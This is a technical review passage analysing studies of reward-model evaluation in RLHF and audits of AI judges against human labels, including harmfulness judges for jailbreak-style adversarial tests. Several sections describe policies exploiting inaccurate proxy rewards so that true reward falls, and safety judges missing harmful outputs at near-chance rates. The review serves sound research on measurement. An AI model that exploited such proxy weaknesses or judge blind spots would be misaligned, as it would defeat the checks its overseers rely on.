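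Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, so the final scale depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large values. The loss also depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change it.

### Ten reward models with partly reversed labels

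In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy to write responses that a reward model scores highly. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the policy and raises the probability of those that score better than expected.

Researchers can't ask people about every response that such a policy writes, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, let one reward model stand in for human preferences. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they compared a policy optimised for the proxy with one optimised for the true reward:

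share of possible gain = [J(proxy-trained) − J(start)] / [J(true-trained) − J(start)]

Here J is a policy's average true reward. If optimising the true reward raises J by 2 points and optimising the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for best-of-N. For PPO, accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variance in results, and proxies with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The experiment may also overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality. Its reward models shared a starting point and differed mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on, whereas commercial reward models differ in many other ways.

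Accuracy predicted the results better on some test pairs than on others. The most informative pairs for best-of-N had a chosen response of middling quality and a rejected one of low quality, while those for PPO had a chosen response near the top and a rejected one in the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which pushes the policy towards responses where only errors near the top of the ranking still matter. Taking the test responses from the model being optimised did not consistently improve the predictions.

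The subject of the test prompts mattered too, but only for best-of-N. Accuracy on maths prompts had a Spearman correlation with maths results of 0.61 for best-of-N and 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

They also tried other statistics, using five responses per prompt instead of two. The table gives each statistic's Spearman correlation with the share of possible gain.

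| Statistic | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation, five responses | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation, five responses | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Extra responses helped a little, but the gains were about as large as the margin of error. Pearson's correlation, which uses the size of the scores, did no better than Spearman's, which uses only their order. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, predicted almost nothing.

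Wen and colleagues then asked what accuracy should imply if a proxy is the true reward plus independent normal noise. Let d be the share of any extra proxy score that is real on average, so that a response scoring one point higher is truly better by d points. They solved the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / 180°

An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, and 90% gives d = 0.90. By the earlier results on normal errors, true reward should then keep rising with more optimisation. It roughly did when the true reward was the reward model trained on unaltered labels. When it was instead a model trained with 15% of labels reversed, true reward eventually fell for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors therefore can't all have been independent normal noise, and accuracy did not reveal the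 difference.

### Benchmark scores and real training runs

The best evidence that accuracy predicts downstream performance comes from the makers of two benchmarks. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. They drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and scored each reward model's top choices on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on these tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, the correlation is better evidence that the benchmark can identify bad reward models than that it can choose between two good ones.

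The results for PPO were less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, which scored close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference pairs.

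Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They came from a different base model than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setting instead of using the finished model.

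Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies with nine reward models and asked people to judge the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random place in the ranking. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

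The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the scores better than any other statistic that Frick and colleagues tried, and their evaluations reached a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably also somewhat too high, because they compared many combinations of statistic and prompt type on the same nine results.

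The Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. However, Frick and colleagues computed them on each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots, not on individual responses. A reward model can rank the chatbots nearly correctly while making many mistakes on individual answers, because the mistakes average out. Athene-RM-70B, for example, had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on the chatbots but an accuracy of only 67% on pairs of responses.

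Accuracy predicted the final results slightly better, with a correlation of 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the types of prompt on which each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final results. All nine reward models were already strong on that benchmark, and selecting models for high scores in this way can weaken or reverse the scores' correlation with other measures.

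Best-of-N and this version of DPO use only the order of the rewards. PPO also uses their size, which may help explain why accuracy predicts its results less well. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Malik and colleagues found that the match between reward model and policy mattered most.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how the size of the differences between a reward model's scores affects learning. They define reward variance as the variance of those scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. Accuracy doesn't determine reward variance, because a reward model can rank every response correctly while giving them all nearly the same score.

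PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. The effect of variance on them is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number per response, its logit, where a higher logit makes the response more likely. Ignoring the KL penalty, each training step changes a response's logit in proportion to

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

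Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If the reward model scores them 1 and −1, each logit moves by 0.5 times the step size. If it scores them 0.01 and −0.01, each moves by 0.005 times the step size. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but learning starts 100 times more slowly with the second.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

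They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, while the inaccurate one scores a single good response far above everything else, so the policy quickly learns to write it. The second proof covers only simple policies like the one above, and both proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training uses estimates.

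To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with different reward models for the same number of steps. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five of the others were trained on data with varying shares of on-policy pairs, which are pairs of responses written by the policy. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

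| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the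 highest correlation, 0.94.

These correlations are limited evidence. With six reward models, the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Accuracy's negative correlation is due largely to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The slow progress under the squeezed reward and, at first, under the true reward is stronger evidence, because both had perfect accuracy and low variance.

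High variance is also a drawback when the rewards are wrong, because the true reward levelled off sooner with longer training and could fall. Accuracy matters more during longer training, since it limits how far the policy can raise its score without increasing the true reward. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², but it has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by c and taking larger steps, which a developer could do anyway. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. After this rescaling, the variance measures how far apart a reward model scores the responses that this particular policy writes.

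### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Because reward variance depends on the policy's responses, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good response A, and another only to good response B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the policies start out equally good.

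They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies on four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, but not true reward, because it was too inaccurate. A single ranking of reward models, like those benchmarks publish, can't be right for every policy. Low variance might also help explain the poor results Malik and colleagues saw with mismatched base models, though their experiments don't test this.

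Later work has found similar failures with newer reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which give a written judgement rather than only a score. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This single comparison shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies, but not how often this happens.

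*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes replacing ordinary accuracy with a measure that accounts for the likely harm of each error. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although an error on a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect at first, and some errors may even help training. The new measure usually correlates better with performance after RLHF, but the correlation can still be weak. Better test pairs may also strengthen it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow personal preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

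### How serious the ranking errors are

Accuracy also doesn't show how confident a reward model is when it ranks a pair wrongly. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) tried to make such errors less severe by training on graded preferences. In their data, people rated one response against another on a seven-point scale from significantly worse to significantly better. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses only which response won. Their ordinal model also learns cutoffs on the margin, the difference between the two responses' reward scores, so that a small margin means "slightly better" and a large one "significantly better".

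Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench, using reward models built from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Standard Bradley-Terry | Ordinal model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin of those errors | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest margin | about 20 | no more than 2.5 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's errors are much less severe than the standard model's, and that it errs mainly on ambiguous cases. The raw margins do not support this conclusion, because the two models use different scales. The ordinal method penalises large cutoffs, which also keeps the rewards small. Without that penalty, its rewards and cutoffs grow together without limit. The standard model's average error is 7.6 times larger than the ordinal model's, and its largest error is about 8 times larger. These ratios are what one would expect if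 the errors were equally severe and the standard model's scale were eight times wider.

Errors of 2.5 are also not small on the ordinal model's own scale. In a related training run with the same method, held-out chosen responses scored around 0 to 2 and rejected ones around −1 to −2, so a typical correct margin was roughly 1 to 4. This objection doesn't apply to the fall from 433 errors to 282, because accuracy doesn't depend on scale.

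One remedy is to divide each model's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards on the same data, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) do in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An error of 20 from a model whose rewards have a standard deviation of 8 is then the same size as an error of 2.5 from a model whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

Another test by Afsharrad and colleagues avoids the problem by fitting separate cutoffs to each reward model. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model predicted the strength of people's preferences to within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best of three older methods reached 48.7%, even with cutoffs fitted to its margins after training. This is better evidence that graded training makes the margins more meaningful. Afsharrad and colleagues expect such margins to help in reinforcement learning, but they tested only the reward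 models, not policies trained on them.

### Turning margins into probabilities

A margin is easier to interpret as the probability that the model is right. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, measured how well this interpretation works for a reward model trained on ordinary conversations. They used each user's next message to infer their satisfaction with the previous response, on a scale from 1 to 4, and trained the model to predict that satisfaction level.

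To test its calibration, they converted margins into probabilities by Platt scaling:

confidence = σ(a × margin + b)

Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the test pairs and checked the result on the other half. Because a adjusts to each model's scale, models with very different margins can be compared fairly. WildReward had an expected calibration error of 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM. Accuracy was also higher on pairs with larger margins, rising from about 78% to 87% when they kept only the half of the pairs with margins above 0.2. A developer could use such a cutoff to send the less certain pairs to people or to a stronger model.

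Good calibration alone does not make a reward model useful. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a reward model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good response from a bad one. This may be why calibration error predicted so little in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Calibrated margins also don't necessarily make scores comparable across prompts, which matters when filtering out every response below a fixed score. Peng and colleagues tested this with 948 responses to different prompts, checking how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that did not. WildReward did significantly better than several Bradley-Terry models, as expected, since Bradley-Terry training does not fix the level of scores for each prompt. But the labels came from the same automatic method that produced WildReward's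 training data, which probably gave it an advantage.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward and ArmoRM to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM, although ArmoRM has the higher RewardBench score (90.4, against 86.0 for the larger version of WildReward). Calibration can't have caused this difference directly, because the method uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt. WildReward probably selected better pairs from the policy's own responses, which its lower RewardBench accuracy didn't indicate.

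## Audits of AI judges against human labels

Audits of AI judges against human labels differ in which outputs people labelled and how the auditors treated unclear cases. Either choice can change the measured agreement more than switching AI judges would.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The newest models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from early 2026. The judges compared pairs of responses from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled by human experts, who could also call a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

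On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the gap's size to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement.

Balanced labels actually lower it. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squared rates, which is smallest when all labels are equally common. It is then one half for two labels and one third for three. An agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of 0.70 with two balanced labels and 0.78 with three. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is

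pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) · pₑ / (1 − pₑ)

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. At 85% raw agreement, kappa would then be 7.5 percentage points lower than raw agreement, but they found gaps of 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Both figures could describe the same items only if chance agreement were 0.69, the level expected with two labels split 81 to 19.

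A better explanation is that the two statistics are computed on different sets of pairs. Norman and colleagues say their raw agreement excludes pairs that people called a tie, but they describe kappa on MT-Bench as a three-label statistic. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie and split the other 80 evenly between the two answers. A judge that never calls a tie and matches people on 68 of those 80 has 85% raw agreement with ties excluded. With ties included, agreement is 68%, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.47.

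Norman and colleagues don't explicitly say that kappa includes ties, but the original MT-Bench results are consistent with this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn votes excluding ties and 66% including them. With chance agreement at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

The other two benchmarks provide a further check. The table averages the 21 judges' results and adds the kappa that the same raw agreement would give if the two labels were equally common.

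| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Kappa expected with two balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| JudgeBench | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| RewardBench | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Kappa is close to the expected value on the two benchmarks without human ties and far below it on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues describe RewardBench's labels as imbalanced, but they had randomised the response order so that the chosen response was equally likely to come first or second. Before that change, the chosen response always came first, and kappa was zero for every judge because chance agreement equals raw agreement when the reference has only one label.

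Safety labels are often nearly all the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges decided whether a model had refused various requests, such as requests for financial advice. For the Telugu versions, their labels matched 99.2% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 because almost every label was "no".

The low kappa on MT-Bench still fairly describes how judges handle three labels. They do seem to avoid ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties, even though that label also covered pairs in which both responses were poor. A judge that rarely reports that both responses are poor could be a problem in a safety test, and leaving out ties hides this. The 85% agreement without ties is more relevant to choosing the better of two clearly different responses.

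The average judge's kappa of 0.44 in the 2026 audit is also less alarming because a second human expert would have done about as well. The 2023 experts agreed with one another on 63% of first-turn votes with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.44.

### Unstable rankings and repeatable verdicts

The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (the largest shift is given as 14 places in the abstract and 15 in the results). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. Norman and colleagues also name Claude Opus 4.6, but it is fourth on RewardBench in their table of ranks.

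Part of this instability is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges ranked 5th to 17th had kappas from 0.465 down to 0.430. With 2,391 comparisons, the 95% margin of error for one judge's kappa is roughly ±0.03, and probably wider because the comparisons share only 80 questions. The order of those 13 judges therefore means little.

Llama's fall is too large to be noise. It matched 66% of JudgeBench labels, compared with 96% for the two best judges, and the margin of error is about five points. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, while JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one, and a judge can be good at the first and poor at the second. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the reasoning of several models to make the comparison even, so the JudgeBench results may understate what those models can do on maths and coding.

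Repeating a test checks a judge's consistency without human labels. Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs three to five times, at a setting that removes most randomness, and measured how well each judge agreed with itself. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.977, but swapping changed its verdict on only 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs. Repeatability alone doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

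Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half, counting both orders. They report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges they single out as repeatable but biased. These figures seem too high for the share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped. A judge that prefers the same response in both orders picks each position once, so without ties the bias can be at most half the share of verdicts that change, or about 0.095 for Qwen. The calculation may have included ties, or the published figures may be the difference between the two positions' shares.

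The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret than average position bias and detects changes that the average can hide. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs. Its changes presumably went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

The audit also found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between any judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the responses. This is encouraging because older judges often favoured long answers. But a judge that favours long answers on some questions and short ones on others could also have a correlation near zero.

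### Why noisy items flatter a judge

All these figures treat each human label as equally reliable. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates items on which people agreed from those on which they didn't. Its main example is MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had five human labels. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, and its label for each item was the most common of 20 answers.

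| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha among annotators | Alpha, judge and human majority | Judge matches human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another, but it agrees with them much less than they do with one another on items where all annotators gave the same label. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in MT-Bench preferences.

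When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement on that item is zero, but any third label must match one of them. On such items, a coin flip therefore agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. Now suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of the items where the annotators agree.

| Items on which the annotators disagree | Agreement between annotators | Average agreement of judge with an annotator |
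|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 88% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% |
| 40% | 60% | 74% |

The judge has the same error rate on the clear items in every row. It appears to overtake the human annotators only because they disagree with one another more often. A developer could get this result by validating a judge on vague questions or with careless annotators.

The overall MNLI comparison also favours the judge because its 0.72 measures agreement with a majority, which is less noisy than any single person, while the 0.70 measures agreement between two people. The published shares imply that two annotators agreed on about 80% of items. One annotator would match the majority of the other four on about 84%, counting an even split as half a match. The judge matched the majority on 82%, so overall it was close to a single annotator but not better.

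The score of 1.00 was guaranteed because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for unanimous labels. A sixth annotator would probably disagree with the other five sometimes, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates the judge's disadvantage. The more useful result is that the judge contradicted all five people on 11% of these items. These cases made up about a third of all its disagreements with the human majority. In a safety test, they would include outputs that every annotator recognised as harmful but the judge did not.

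Splitting the results this way requires several labels per item, and many validation sets have only one. It also can't show whether people disagreed because some were careless or because the item had more than one reasonable answer.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the second possibility. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, may depend on a cultural context that the instructions don't mention. Most validations require each rater to pick one label, a format called forced choice. The alternative is to have raters mark every label they consider reasonable, which is called a response set.

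Suppose 30% of people consider only "toxic" a reasonable label for some comment, 30% only "not toxic", and 40% both. If those who accept both pick "toxic" 80% of the time, the comment gets 62% "toxic" votes. A judge with the same 30/30/40 split over repeated runs, but which picks "toxic" only 20% of the time when it accepts both, answers "toxic" in 38% of runs. Its majority label differs from the human one, so the validation records an error. Another judge that accepts only "toxic" in every run matches the human majority. Forced-choice validation therefore scores the second judge higher, although the first more accurately reflects which labels people consider reasonable.

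Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, so how people record their labels can determine which judge looks best.

An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), defines two performance measures that are closer to how developers use judges. Both apply a cutoff, such as labelling an output toxic if at least half of raters would. Decision consistency is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human panel fall on the same side of the cutoff, which matters for filtering. Estimation bias is the share of outputs the judge labels toxic minus the share people label toxic, which matters for reporting how common a behaviour is.

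Neither measure can replace the other. A judge that misses 50 toxic outputs and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones has an estimation bias of zero but would be a poor filter. Response sets also don't determine which view of an ambiguous output should count, so someone still has to choose the cutoff.

### Fourteen models checking feedback on code

Other tasks have answers that experts can label as right or wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled about 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found roughly 7.5% invalid.

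Sensitivity here is the share of valid feedback that a judge approves, and specificity is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%, so they approved more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

Accuracy hides a judge's failure to reject invalid feedback. Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones. In a set of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it approves 888 of the 925 valid items and rejects 19 of the 75 invalid ones. Its accuracy is 91%, while approving everything would give 92.5%. Its kappa of 0.24 is low enough to signal a problem, but it doesn't show that the judge approves 56 of the 75 invalid items.

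The judge's errors also make models look more alike than they are. For any model, the share of feedback that this judge approves is

share approved = 0.75 + 0.21 × (true share valid)

The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback valid. The formula converts these rates to 93.2% and 95.0%. It multiplies the difference between the models by Youden's J, which is 0.21 here, so 8.9 points shrink to 1.9. A judge with a low J can therefore hide a large difference between models. The order of the models stays the same, so a rank correlation would still be perfect.

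The judges overestimated quality on average, as Jain and colleagues stress, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge put the valid share of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%) of the judges. Its J of 0.37 means that it separated good feedback from bad better than a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, although Jain and colleagues treat its results as a sign of unreliability.

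A majority vote of all 14 judges had a specificity of only 19.2%, because the judges tended to approve the same bad feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected, a threshold they needed human labels to choose. This raised specificity to 30.9%, kept sensitivity at 95.5% and reduced the largest error in a model's estimated valid share to 2.8 points.

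Their most accurate method used human labels for five of the six models to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, then used those estimates to correct the approval rates. This reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it checks, which might not hold for a new model with an unfamiliar style.

About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, mostly because of formatting faults, and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points before repairs and 4.8 after. The study covers only one kind of task, so its error rates may not apply to other judging tasks. But the experts labelled all the feedback from each of the six models, including items the judges had approved, so the study could measure both kinds of error.

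### Harmfulness labels for flagged outputs only

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an output is harmful. The outputs came from adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model comply with harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 outputs from four open models on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the audit counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The research team reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of their decisions on harmfulness, so the labels were reasonably reliable.

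To limit costs, the audit had people label only outputs that StrongREJECT, an AI judge, had already flagged, since most outputs in such tests are plain refusals. The audit therefore can't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. It can measure other judges' misses only among the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, so it can't estimate their overall sensitivity either.

The audit then compared the human labels with four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. It used 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy which the audit gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Moving the cutoff would not have helped much. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the type of test, so it barely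 ranked harmful outputs above harmless ones.

This near-chance result is strong evidence that the judges are unreliable on outputs that another judge has flagged, but weaker evidence about all outputs, because the selection removed the easy cases. If StrongREJECT flags 5% of outputs, and a second judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest, the second judge's overall accuracy is about 97%. A high published accuracy and a near-chance result can therefore both be correct if they come from such different samples. However, the flagged outputs determine the reported success rate, so poor accuracy on them makes that rate unreliable.

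The annotators also labelled whether a model was willing to comply, not whether its answer would work. A judge designed to detect usable harmful information could disagree with these labels without being wrong by its own standard.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports conflicting figures for the share of flagged outputs that were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts also add up to 6,642, while the introduction gives the total as 6,442. The swapped percentages matter because the harmful share is StrongREJECT's precision on the sample, and a judge with 22% precision is much less reliable than one with 78%.

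The counts are probably right. The audit reports fewer outputs at each higher score on the 1-to-5 scale. If so, the top three scores can't account for more than 60% of the outputs, which rules out 78%.

False alarms on this scale can change which test method looks most effective. Researchers usually count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs for a request. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of 100 independent harmless outputs 63% of the time. The audit corrected for false alarms by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the method with the highest uncorrected rate had the lowest corrected rate.

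Multiplying the judge's flag rates by its precision removes false alarms but doesn't account for the harmful outputs it missed, so the corrected rates may be too low. Labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs would help estimate how many it missed. If people found nothing harmful in 300 of them, the harmful share of unflagged outputs would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, which could still be many outputs in a large test.

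Agreement among the judges did not help find their errors. For several of the harmful behaviours tested, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

### Similar correlations and different errors

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared scores rather than the labels used in the audits above, and reported the size and direction of the judges' errors alongside the usual correlations. The judges were Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two models small enough to run on a personal computer. They scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a small and very old model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people also scored the answers.

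| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| 95% interval | 25.7 to 29.9 | 17.0 to 20.5 |
| Mean bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |

The two judges are hard to tell apart by correlation because the intervals overlap almost completely, but their errors differ clearly. Llama 3 8B scored answers 23 points too high on average, and its typical error was about nine points larger than Qwen's. It was also more repeatable, so a developer choosing by repeatability would have picked the worse judge.

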